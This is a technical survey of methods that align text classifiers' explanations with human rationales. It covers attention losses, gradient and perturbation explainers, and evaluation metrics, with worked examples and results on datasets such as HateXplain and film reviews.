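# Model-agnostic and architecture-specific methods for aligning text classifiers with human explanations

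## Human rationales, explanation losses and degrees of access to a model

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or hateful, offensive and normal for social media posts. Developers train it on texts that people have labelled. Those people can also mark the words that justify each label, which researchers call a rationale. Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko proposed in 2007 that a classifier could learn from rationales as well as labels. Today the classifier is usually a neural network, and a common way to use rationales is to add an explanation loss, a term in the training objective meant to steer which words the network relies on.

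Explanation losses differ in what they need from the classifier. Some compare the human rationale with attention weights, which only certain networks have. Others need gradients, and some need only the classifier's outputs. These requirements determine which models a method works with and how much computation it takes, and they may also affect whether training changes what the classifier relies on.

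### A film review and its rationale

Given the review "This film is great and I loved it!", a sentiment classifier might return probabilities of 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative. An annotator who labels the review positive would probably mark "great" and "loved", and those two words are the rationale.

A classifier could also reach the right answer from the exclamation mark. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered half of their 500 training film reviews so that sentences ended in exclamation marks in the positive reviews and in question marks in the negative ones. They then trained BERT, a widely used language model, in the ordinary way. It reached a perfect F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) on test reviews altered in the same way, and 0.83 on unaltered reviews. When they swapped the punctuation marks between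 the classes, the score fell to zero.

Training data can also contain misleading cues by accident. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. Its predictions relied partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Held-out texts from the same collection share this pattern, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

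A model can also rely on the words that annotators marked and still choose the wrong label. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) shows a hateful post that BERT wrongly labelled "offensive", although it relied on several of the marked words.

### The general objective

Training adjusts the classifier's weights, written θ, so as to make a total loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

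The first term is the classification loss, normally cross-entropy. For each training text, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95 and about 2.3 when it is 0.10.

The second term is the explanation loss. In the formulation of *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024), an explainer, meaning any procedure that scores each word for its contribution to the prediction, runs on the classifier, and a mismatch function compares the scores with the rationale. Suppose the explainer gives "great" 0.35, the exclamation mark 0.30, "film" 0.20, "loved" 0.10, and each of the other five words 0.01. If the target is 0.5 for each of the two marked words, "great" and "loved", and zero elsewhere, the mean absolute error over the nine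 tokens is 0.12. The error shrinks as weight moves from "film" and the exclamation mark to the marked words. The explainer used in the loss is called guided, and all others are called non-guided. Some explanation losses use no explainer. One, the contrastive rationale loss, falls when the class score for the rationale rises relative to the score for random words from the same text.

The number λ sets the weight of the explanation loss relative to the classification loss. At zero, training is ordinary, and at very large values the labels hardly matter. Developers have to tune λ for each loss and dataset because explanation losses differ enormously in size. On an untrained BERT and long film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues measured 0.0000008 for a mean squared error on attention and 0.99 for a loss that sums the attention outside the rationale. The same λ could make the first loss negligible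 and the second large enough to outweigh the classification loss. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, instead give the two losses weights that add up to one. Weights of 0.2 on the classification loss and 0.8 on the explanation loss correspond to λ = 4.

The method needs rationales only during training, and the finished classifier takes in text alone. Not every training text needs a rationale. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, switch off the extra loss term for normal posts, which have no rationales. To check whether the classifier's explanations have come closer to human ones, researchers also need rationales for some test texts.

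### How explainers score words

Most classifiers in this literature are transformer encoders, such as BERT. The network splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and puts a special classification token, CLS, in front. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's vector takes in a mixture of information from all the tokens. The attention weights are the proportions of that mixture, so for any one token they are never negative and add up to one. A layer computes several such mixtures in parallel, each by a separate attention head. After the last layer, a small classification layer turns the CLS vector into class probabilities. Since the label comes from the CLS vector, researchers usually take the attention weights from CLS to the other tokens as the explanation. But by the upper layers, the vector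 for a word such as "great" also holds information from the rest of the sentence, so a large weight there need not mean that the word itself mattered. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, suggest that this mixing is why attention weights often explain predictions badly.

An input gradient gives, for each number in a word's vector, the rate at which the class score would change if that number changed slightly. To get one score per word, a common method called input × gradient multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products. For example, if the vector of "great" were (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient (0.8, 0.2), the score would be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The calculation works for any differentiable model, which includes practically all neural networks, with or without attention. It doesn't work for a random forest, because the forest's yes-or-no splits give its output no useful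 slope.

LIME, the explainer Ribeiro and colleagues used to find the "Posting" problem, needs only the model's output probabilities. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each one. Then it fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's probabilities from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. If the probability of "positive" drops whenever "great" is missing, "great" gets a large coefficient. The linear model only has to be accurate for texts similar to the original, but if the classifier behaves very irregularly even on those, the explanation may be poor. LIME is also slow for use in a training loop. Resck and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies for every text they explained.

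SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, also compares predictions with and without particular words, but it divides the credit by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Here F is the set of all words in the text, S is a subset without word i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. A word's score is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the words could be added. For example, suppose a text has two words, "great" and "loved", and the model returns 0.50 for an empty text, 0.80 for "great", 0.70 for "loved" and 0.95 for both. "Great" adds 0.30 if it is added first and 0.25 if it is added second, so its score is 0.275. The same calculation gives "loved" a score of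 0.175. The two scores add up to 0.45, which is the difference between the outputs for the full text (0.95) and the empty text (0.50).

Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical, since a post of 23 words has more than eight million subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of altered texts. It uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with a weighting that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the solution recovers the Shapley values. It needs only the model's outputs. Other versions, such as Deep SHAP, are faster because they work through the layers of a neural network, but they need access to those layers.

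### Degrees of access

The explainers and losses above make different demands on the classifier.

| Access | What the method reads | Which classifiers qualify | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Class scores or probabilities for whole and altered texts | Any | LIME, Kernel SHAP, the contrastive rationale loss |
| Outputs and gradients | Also the slope of a class score with respect to the input | Differentiable models | Input × gradient and losses on it |
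| Attention weights | Internal weights from chosen layers and heads | Networks with attention | Attention losses |
| A changed architecture | Parts that the developer adds for the purpose | Models built or rebuilt to fit | An extra attention layer, or a module that picks out a rationale before a second module classifies |

A method is model-agnostic if it assumes nothing about the model's internal structure. Ribeiro and colleagues apply the term to explainers, meaning that they treat the model as a black box. A method that requires attention weights or a changed architecture is architecture-specific. Gradient methods fall between the two because they work across many architectures but need a differentiable model.

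Resck and colleagues claim that their contrastive loss is both model-agnostic and explainer-agnostic. A training method is explainer-agnostic if it is not tied to any one explainer. A method can be model-agnostic without being explainer-agnostic. For example, a developer could penalise the distance between LIME's scores and the human rationale. This loss would make no assumption about the model's structure, since LIME makes none, but it would target LIME's scores in particular. Training could then improve those scores without changing other explainers' scores.

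An explanation loss with either property still requires control of training. A customer who reaches a classifier only through a web service can run LIME on it, given enough queries, but cannot apply any explanation loss, because all of them work by changing the classifier's weights. "Outputs only" describes what the formula of the loss contains. Training with the loss still requires an optimiser, which for a neural network needs gradients with respect to the weights. These are different from the input gradients in the table, which describe how the score responds to the words.

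### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers evaluate explanations separately for plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how closely an explanation agrees with the human rationale, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used for its prediction. If the classifier in the example relies on the exclamation mark, an explanation that highlights it is faithful but implausible, while one that highlights "great" and "loved" looks sensible but misleads readers about what the model used. Most papers take their measures from the ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, which put seven datasets with human rationales into one format and proposed a common set of metrics.

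Token F1 compares two sets of words. Keep the three highest-scoring tokens from the example: "great", the exclamation mark and "film". One of the three is in the rationale, so precision is 1/3. The explainer found one of the two marked words, so recall is 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

IoU F1 compares spans, which are runs of neighbouring words. The intersection over union (IoU) of two spans is the number of words they share divided by the number they cover together. In ERASER, a highlighted span counts as a hit if its IoU with some span in the rationale exceeds 0.5. If the annotator marked "a great film", the highlight "great film" would count (2/3), but "great" alone would not (1/3).

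Two other measures use the full ranking of the words, so they need no cut-off. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen rationale word outranks a randomly chosen other word. The example has two rationale words and seven others, which makes 14 pairs. "Great" outranks all seven other words and "loved" outranks five, so AUC is 12/14, or 0.86. Random scores would give about 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision as the cut-off moves down the ranking. It is commonly computed by averaging the precision at each rationale word. "Great" ranks first, with precision 1, and "loved" ranks fourth, with precision 2/4, so the average is 0.75. Ferreira and colleagues warn that AUC can look too favourable when the rationale is a small part of a text, as it is in long reviews. The same set of scores gives 0.4, 0.75 or 0.86, depending on the measure.

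The standard test of faithfulness is to delete words and measure how the prediction changes. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed. If the classifier gives the whole review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and removing "great", "film" and the exclamation mark to leave "This is and I loved it" lowers that to 0.60, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. High values are good because they show that the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted words remain. If "film great!" alone gets 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05, and here a low value is good. Sufficiency is negative when the probability rises without the rest of the text. Many papers average both measures over several cut-offs, typically the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

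Papers report sufficiency with different signs, so a reader comparing their tables can easily mistake a loss for a gain. DeYoung and colleagues and Eilertsen and colleagues report the fall itself, so lower is better. Resck and colleagues multiply it by −1, so higher is better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, set any negative fall to zero and subtract the result from one, which gives a score from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The fall of 0.05 in the example would appear as 0.05, −0.05 or 0.95, respectively.

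Explainers applied to the same model can rank differently on plausibility and faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues applied several explainers to a single BERT-based classifier of film reviews. Attention agreed best with the annotators, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129. Random scores gave an AUPRC of 0.259 and a comprehensiveness of 0.058, so LIME agreed with the annotators barely more than chance on these reviews, although it picked out words that mattered to the classifier.

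Carton and colleagues ran the deletion tests on human rationales from six datasets. On five of the six, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, than for logistic regression or random forests, both much simpler models. The metrics are partly responsible. One classifier in the study answered "no attack" even for an empty text. For a harmless comment in which annotators had marked nothing, the empty rationale scored 0.971 on sufficiency and zero on comprehensiveness. These scores reflect the model's default answer and provide little information about the rationale. Comparisons of such scores are safest within one model, or after a correction for what the model predicts from an empty text.

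### The main datasets

Four collections of English texts recur in the experiments.

- **HateXplain** holds 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, which three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Mathew and colleagues collected rationales only for hateful and offensive posts, where annotators marked between five and six tokens on average in posts of about 23. Agreement on the labels was moderate (Krippendorff's α of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and in 919 posts all three annotators chose different classes.
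- **Movie Reviews** has 2,000 long reviews, positive or negative, of about 774 words each. The rationales cover about 11% of the words, and as Carton and colleagues note, the annotators had no instruction to mark all the evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues call this collection IMDb, a name that other papers use for a different set of reviews without rationales.
- **SST-2**, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences from film reviews, 6,920 of them for training. Nobody marked rationales in it directly. Annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence, and Carton and colleagues wrote a procedure that turns the strongly rated phrases into rationales, which cover about a third of the words.
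- **Tweet Sentiment Extraction** contains about 27,000 positive, negative and neutral tweets. The rationale of a neutral tweet is mostly the whole tweet, so Resck and colleagues usually drop that class. That leaves 16,330 tweets of 17.5 words on average, with rationales of 4.7 words.

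## Losses on attention weights

An attention loss steers a classifier by comparing its attention weights with a rationale. The classifier already computes these weights for every text, so the comparison adds little computation. Papers differ on which attention weights to supervise, what target weights to derive from the marked words, and how to measure the distance between attention and target. These choices matter because some targets make training push attention away from a marked word.

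### Choosing the attention weights

BERT-base, the size of BERT that most of these experiments use, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. For a text of *n* tokens, each head produces an *n* × *n* table of attention weights, with one row per token, so one text yields 144 tables. Most methods use only the row for the CLS token. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, researchers expect this row to change most when they train BERT for a particular task.

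The alternative is to average all the rows, so that a word's score is the attention it receives from the whole text. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, tried both. The average worked better on HateXplain, while the CLS row worked better on HateBRXplain, a collection of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, with rationales from two experts.

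Researchers agree less about which layers and heads to supervise. In the literature that Herrewijnen and colleagues reviewed, some supervise every head in every layer, some a fraction of the heads in each layer, and others only the last layer. Stacey and colleagues compared several subsets in 2022 and gained the most accuracy from supervising only the top three heads. A method that supervises several heads can compare each one with the rationale or average them first. Averaging is the looser constraint, because if one head puts 0.9 of its attention on a word and another puts 0.1 there, the average of 0.5 may match the target although neither head does.

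### Target weights and temperature

A rationale is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each marked word. Attention weights add up to one, so most methods first turn the rationale into weights that do the same. Some divide each one by the number of marked words. Others apply a softmax with a temperature τ, where *r* is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other:

$$t_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

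For example, an annotator might mark "hate" in the review "I hate this movie". Ignoring BERT's special tokens, the exponentials at a temperature of 1 are 2.718 for "hate" and 1 for each of the other three words. They add up to 5.718, so the target is 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each other word. At a temperature of 0.2, the exponential for "hate" is e⁵, or 148.4, and the targets are 0.980 and 0.007.

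Now suppose that the classifier puts 0.7 of its attention on "hate" and 0.1 on each other word. The cross-entropy between target and attention is

$$-\sum_i t_i \ln a_i$$

which comes to 1.378 at temperature 1 and 0.395 at temperature 0.2. Uniform attention, with 0.25 on every word, gives 1.386 at both temperatures. At temperature 1, then, a classifier that concentrates on "hate" does hardly better than one that treats all four words alike.

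This is because the loss is lowest when attention equals the target, and 0.7 is well above 0.475. The lowest possible cross-entropy at temperature 1 is 1.268, and training would reach it by moving attention away from "hate". A classifier with 0.97 on "hate" and 0.01 on each other word would have a loss of 2.431, much higher than the loss for uniform attention. At temperature 0.2, the same classifier would have a loss of 0.121, close to the minimum of 0.119.

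The temperature therefore sets how strongly attention should favour the marked words. A marked word's target is e^(1/τ) times that of an unmarked word, or 2.7 times at temperature 1 and 148 times at 0.2. A ratio of 2.7 is weak in a long text. If annotators marked 55 of 500 tokens, the marked tokens' combined target is 25% of the attention at temperature 1, compared with 11% under uniform attention, and 95% at 0.2. Dividing by the number of marked words corresponds to a temperature close to zero, where the marked words' combined target is all of the attention.

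This also explains the tiny squared errors on long film reviews. In the 500-token text, the targets at temperature 1 are 0.0046 for a marked token and 0.0017 for any other, while uniform attention gives each token 0.0020. The mean squared error is 0.0000008, the same as Herrewijnen and colleagues measured on an untrained BERT.

When several people annotate the same text, the temperature also controls how much their disagreement affects the target. Suppose three people mark a post and *r* is the share who marked each word. At temperature 0.2, a word that all three marked gets 5.3 times the target of a word that two marked, compared with only 1.4 times at temperature 1.

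### Comparison functions

Cross-entropy is one of several functions that measure the mismatch. The table shows four of them for the example, once with attention of 0.7 on "hate" and once with uniform attention.

| Function | τ = 1, attention 0.7 | τ = 1, uniform | τ = 0.2, attention 0.7 | τ = 0.2, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.378 | 1.386 | 0.395 | 1.386 |
| KL divergence | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 1.267 |
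| Mean squared error | 0.0168 | 0.0169 | 0.0262 | 0.178 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.140 | 0.365 |

At temperature 1, every function gives the two classifiers about the same loss, because the target of 0.475 is almost halfway between 0.25 and 0.7. The target is too flat, and changing the function does not fix that.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence from target to attention equals the cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy possible for that target. This minimum is constant, so both losses have the same gradient with respect to the attention weights. This equivalence does not hold for the KL divergence from attention to target.

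Squared error makes small differences smaller still, which is why it needs a large λ on long texts. Absolute error shrinks less.

Two other functions do not need target weights. Order loss, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2022, penalises attention only when some unmarked word gets more weight than a marked one. Giving "hate" 0.28 and each other word 0.24 satisfies it as well as giving them 0.7 and 0.1. Attention mass, which Herrewijnen and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues, adds up the attention on unmarked words. It is 0.3 when "hate" gets 0.7, and 0.75 when attention is uniform. It is zero when all the attention is on marked words, even if only one of them gets any.

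Herrewijnen and colleagues tuned λ and found no loss function that was best across their experiments. Joshi and colleagues left λ at 1 for every function, and only mean absolute error gave significant gains on out-of-domain texts. Because λ was fixed, their comparison partly reflects how large each function's values are.

### The HateXplain recipe

Mathew and colleagues published an attention loss with the HateXplain dataset, and later papers still use the loss as a baseline. For each post, they averaged the annotators' marks and applied a softmax with a temperature. The loss is the cross-entropy between the result and the CLS attention in BERT's last layer, weighted by a λ of 100. Resck and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper and its code, using a temperature of 0.2 and six attention heads.

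The same experiments included a bidirectional recurrent network, an older type of model that reads a text word by word in both directions. The researchers could supervise its attention layer in the same way. The results below use HateXplain's three classes.

| Model | Accuracy | AUPRC of attention | AUPRC of LIME | Comprehensiveness of attention | Comprehensiveness of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
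| Recurrent, ordinary training | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.650 | 0.278 | 0.308 |
| Recurrent, attention loss | 0.629 | 0.841 | 0.685 | 0.281 | 0.343 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 0.690 | 0.778 | 0.747 | 0.447 | 0.436 |
| BERT, attention loss | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.722 | 0.424 | 0.500 |

For the recurrent network, the loss made attention agree much better with the annotators. Agreement also improved a little for the explainer LIME, which the loss did not guide. For BERT, agreement fell for the attention weights, even though the loss was meant to align them, and fell slightly for LIME, from 0.747 to 0.722. The sufficiency of BERT's attention worsened from 0.057 to 0.160 (lower is better), although LIME's comprehensiveness improved.

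The difference in architecture may partly explain this. A recurrent network of this kind has one attention layer near its output, so supervision acts directly on how the model combines the words. BERT's last layer works on vectors that eleven earlier layers have mixed. A developer can't infer from results on the recurrent network that the loss will make BERT's attention more plausible.

The loss did improve one measure of bias, subgroup AUC, from 0.653 to 0.691 for the recurrent network and from 0.762 to 0.807 for BERT. Subgroup AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a toxic post above a normal one when both mention the same identity group. The figures here combine the results for several groups.

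### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues made attention agree with the annotators far more closely on BERT. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), supervises one head. They use the CLS row of head 7 in layer 8, counting both from zero, and give the attention loss a weight of 10. The loss is a mean squared error over the *L* tokens of the text:

$$\ell=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(a_i-r_i)^2$$

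Here *r* is the binary rationale itself, by majority vote of the annotators, and not a set of weights that add up to one. With several marked words the loss can never reach zero, because attention cannot be 1 on all of them. To see what the formula rewards, write *k* for the number of marked words and *m* for the total attention on them:

$$L\,\ell = k-2m+\sum_i a_i^2$$

The middle term favours attention on marked words, and the last one penalises concentration on a few tokens. The loss is lowest when attention is spread equally over all marked words and is zero elsewhere, but it is nearly as low when attention covers only some of them. For a post of 23 tokens with five marked, the loss is 0.200 when attention is spread equally over all tokens, 0.145 over three of the marked words and 0.139 over all five. This may partly explain why SRA highlights few wrong words but misses many right ones,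 with a token precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579.

Eilertsen and colleagues average SRA's results over five random seeds and compare them with two versions of BERT without the loss. One is their own model with the loss weight set to zero, and the other is a baseline BERT from Mathew and colleagues.

| Measure on HateXplain | BERT, Mathew and colleagues | SRA model, weight 0 | SRA, weight 10 |
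|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.684 | 0.696 |
| IoU F1 | 0.130 | 0.019 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.122 | 0.651 |
| AUPRC | 0.778 | not reported | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | not reported | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | not reported | −0.013 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.717 | 0.714 |

IoU F1 is 2.4 times the best earlier result, which was 0.222 for the supervised recurrent network. Accuracy rises by only about one percentage point over the unsupervised run. This gain alone does not show that the rationales helped, since Herrewijnen and colleagues often found similar gains from supervising random words.

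The gain in plausibility depends on the measure. By AUPRC, which uses the whole ranking of the words, SRA's attention agrees with annotators slightly less well than an ordinary BERT's. The unsupervised run (weight 0) also starts unusually low. Its token F1 of 0.122 is about a quarter of the score of Mathew and colleagues' BERT, probably because it is computed from a single head in layer 8, which need not attend to the important words without supervision. Much of SRA's improvement over this run comes from training that head to attend to the words annotators marked.

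Most of the fairness gap between SRA and Mathew and colleagues' BERT, which have subgroup AUCs of 0.714 and 0.762, is not due to the attention loss, because the unsupervised run already scored 0.717. Eilertsen and colleagues credit rationale supervision with better detection of toxic posts that mention identity groups. The AUC for separating these posts from normal posts that don't mention a group is 0.835 for SRA and 0.757 for the older BERT. Most of this difference is also present without the attention loss, since the AUC was 0.817 at weight 0 and 0.819 at weight 10 in the same series of runs.

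The lower comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.447) is harder to interpret because there is no value for weight 0. The standard deviation over SRA's five seeds is 0.019. Sufficiency improved.

On the Portuguese comments, SRA reached an IoU F1 of 0.716, and accuracy again hardly changed. Its comprehensiveness was 0.454, compared with 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP explanations of an ordinary BERTimbau, the Portuguese BERT that SRA also uses. The comparison is approximate because Salles and colleagues computed the LIME and SHAP scores on a tenth of the offensive comments, but the gap is large. It suggests that SRA's predictions depend much less on the words its attention highlights than an ordinary classifier's predictions depend on the words LIME and SHAP identify.

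Eilertsen and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.814 on HateXplain after removing 335 posts with doubtful labels. Two reviewers chose those posts from the model's errors, so removing them was bound to raise the score.

### Does the choice of layer and head matter?

Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend on specific architectural choices. They trained a separate version for each of layers 6 to 11, supervising the average of all heads in that layer. IoU F1 stayed between 0.523 and 0.541, and macro F1, the average of the F1 scores of the three classes, stayed between 0.671 and 0.687. They also tried supervising each of the twelve heads of layer 8 individually, and IoU F1 stayed between 0.528 and 0.551.

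These experiments support only the narrower claim that, within the upper half of BERT-base, the choice of which layer to supervise makes little difference. They test individual heads only in layer 8 and do not cover layers 0 to 5. BERTimbau, the other model in the study, has the same basic design. Although the method is robust to small choices within an architecture, it is still architecture-specific, because a recurrent network has no layer 8 or CLS row to supervise.

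Evidence from other networks is less consistent. When Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later transformer encoder with a modified attention mechanism, classification improved more visibly in BERT. If any head can learn to attend to the rationale while accuracy stays the same, training may change that head without changing how the classifier decides, which would make the flat results across heads less encouraging. Ferreira and colleagues also raise this possibility.

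The choice of target and comparison function can matter more than the choice of head. Muscato and colleagues retrained SRA with soft rationales, which record the share of annotators who marked each word, and soft labels, which record the share who chose each class. With a KL loss, AUPRC on HateXplain was 0.798, compared with 0.753 for the original SRA and 0.778 for an ordinary BERT. IoU F1 was 0.530 with the KL loss and 0.372 with soft cross-entropy. Cross-entropy and KL from target to attention give the same gradients, so the function alone cannot explain this gap unless KL was computed in the opposite direction. The study used one fixed random seed and changed the label loss together with the rationale loss, so the seed or the label loss could have contributed.

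### Networks built around rationales

An attention loss leaves the classifier's structure unchanged, but other researchers have modified the structure to incorporate rationales. In *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) did this for long documents, treating whole sentences as rationales. For each sentence, their convolutional network slides small filters over groups of neighbouring words and combines each filter's strongest response into a vector.

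Training has two stages. In the sentence stage, the network learns to sort sentences into positive rationales, negative rationales and neutral sentences. Nearly all sentences are neutral, so Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of each kind for every pass through the data. In the document stage, the network adds up the sentence vectors, each multiplied by the estimated probability that the sentence is a rationale, and learns to classify the sum:

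$$x_{\text{doc}}=\sum_j \max(p_j^{+},\,p_j^{-})\;x_j$$

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that sentence *j* is a positive or a negative rationale. A sentence such as "The performances are breathtaking", with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05, gets a weight of 0.80, while a sentence about the plot, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08, gets 0.10. The weights need not add up to one.

On film reviews, the rationale-augmented network reached an accuracy of 90.4%. A similar network that learned its sentence weights from the document labels alone reached 86.7%, and the 2007 method of Zaidan and colleagues, which used rationales in a simpler linear classifier, reached 88.9%. The other four tasks were to judge the risk of bias in clinical trial reports, for example whether the researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random. On these tasks, the rationale-augmented network outperformed the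 network trained on document labels alone by 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points. Information about where to look is especially useful here because each report has about 300 sentences, and on average fewer than one in three reports contains a marked sentence.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the sentences with the highest rationale probabilities are, by construction, those that influenced the classification most. The weights do have more meaning than attention weights in BERT, because each sentence vector contains information from that sentence only, so a sentence with a weight of zero has no effect on the result. But a sentence's effect also depends on the classification layer, which multiplies the document vector by its own weights *w*. Sentence *j* therefore adds its rationale weight times *w*·*x*ⱼ to a class score. A sentence with a rationale weight of 0.8 and a *w*·*x*ⱼ of 0.1 contributes 0.08.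 A sentence with a rationale weight of 0.3 and a *w*·*x*ⱼ of 1.0 contributes 0.30, although it ranks lower as an explanation.

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested whether people prefer such a network's explanations. They trained it again on film reviews, along with the version that learns sentence weights without rationales. For each of 166 test reviews that both networks classified correctly, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the label and two copies of the review, each with one network's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted. The workers chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the label, or called the two equal. A verdict required agreement between at least two workers who had passed a control question.

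They preferred the network trained on rationales for 43% of the reviews and the network trained without them for 20%, and they rated the two equal for the remaining 36%. Excluding ties, they preferred the network trained on rationales about two-thirds of the time. In a separate comparison, the unsupervised network's attention was preferred to random sentences by 57% to 16%, so it was not a trivial baseline. In the examples that Strout and colleagues print, the unsupervised network tends to highlight sentences about the plot, while the network trained on rationales highlights opinions.

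The workers were judging plausibility, since they saw the review, the label and the highlights but could not tell what either network had used to make its prediction. When both networks predicted the wrong label, the supervised network tended to highlight sentences that supported the mistake, while the other highlighted more sentences that supported the correct label. There were too few such reviews for a firm conclusion, but a person checking the system for errors might find the less persuasive explanation more useful.

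### Rationales as a training task

Masked rationale prediction, which Kim, Lee and Sohn proposed in 2022, trains BERT to predict human rationales before fine-tuning it to classify hate speech. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the procedure. For "I hate this movie", the rationale labels are 0, 1, 0 and 0 if an annotator marked only "hate". The method turns each label into a vector, replaces some of these vectors with zeros, and adds the result to the word vectors. BERT then predicts the missing labels from the words and the remaining labels.

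On HateXplain the method reached an accuracy of 0.704 and a subgroup AUC of 0.815, both higher than SRA and the older attention loss. Its attention was not much more plausible than an ordinary BERT's, as IoU F1 rose from 0.130 to 0.141 while AUPRC fell from 0.778 to 0.745. Training never compares attention with the rationale, so there is no particular reason for the weights to match it.

The method therefore suits a developer who wants a better classifier more than one who wants to show users the attention weights. It is unclear whether its attention is more faithful than SRA's. In the comparison by Muscato and colleagues, masked rationale prediction had higher comprehensiveness than SRA on HateXplain (0.479 versus 0.417) but lower comprehensiveness on the Portuguese comments (0.158 versus 0.454). Masked rationale prediction scored better on both datasets in a softer version of the test,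 which perturbs words in proportion to their attention instead of deleting them outright.

### Built-in extractors

UNIREX (Chan et al., 2022) is a framework that trains a classifier together with an extractor, the part of the model that picks out the rationale. One loss compares the extractor's word scores with the human rationale, and another measures faithfulness, based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Combining the two is meant to prevent the extractor from imitating annotators while the classifier relies on something else.

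Resck and colleagues point out that the HateXplain recipe is a special case of this framework that uses the classifier's attention as the extractor and has no faithfulness loss. In UNIREX, the extractor can either share the classifier's language model or have its own. A separate model leaves the extractor freer to fit the rationales, but it adds the memory and computation of a second network.

When an extractor has to select particular words, such as the five with the highest scores, a tiny change in a word's score usually leaves the selection unchanged. Ordinary training therefore has no gradient for adjusting the extractor to help the classifier. REFER (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) uses a differentiable extractor, so training signals from the classifier can pass through the selection step and the two parts can be trained together.

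A built-in extractor produces an explanation with every prediction, without the hundreds of altered copies of the text that LIME needs. If the classifier receives only the extracted words, no other word can influence it directly, which an attention loss cannot guarantee. Other words can still influence it indirectly, because the extractor has read the whole text. For example, the extractor could learn to include a comma whenever the review is positive, and the classifier could learn to treat the comma as evidence of a positive review.

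However, a company with a working classifier can't add the guarantee afterwards. It has to train a new model with the extractor in place, and train the extractor again if it later replaces the underlying language model. The explanations also have a fixed form, so a network that extracts sentences, like that of Zhang and colleagues, cannot show which word in a sentence mattered.

ExpNet (2026) learns to produce explanations from the attention weights of a trained, frozen classifier. The classifier's predictions therefore do not change, including any that rely on a misleading cue such as the punctuation of film reviews. Because ExpNet cannot influence what the classifier relies on, it is a trained explainer rather than an explanation loss in the sense used here. It needs access to attention weights, but a developer can add it to a model that is already in use.

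## Losses on explanations from gradients and altered inputs

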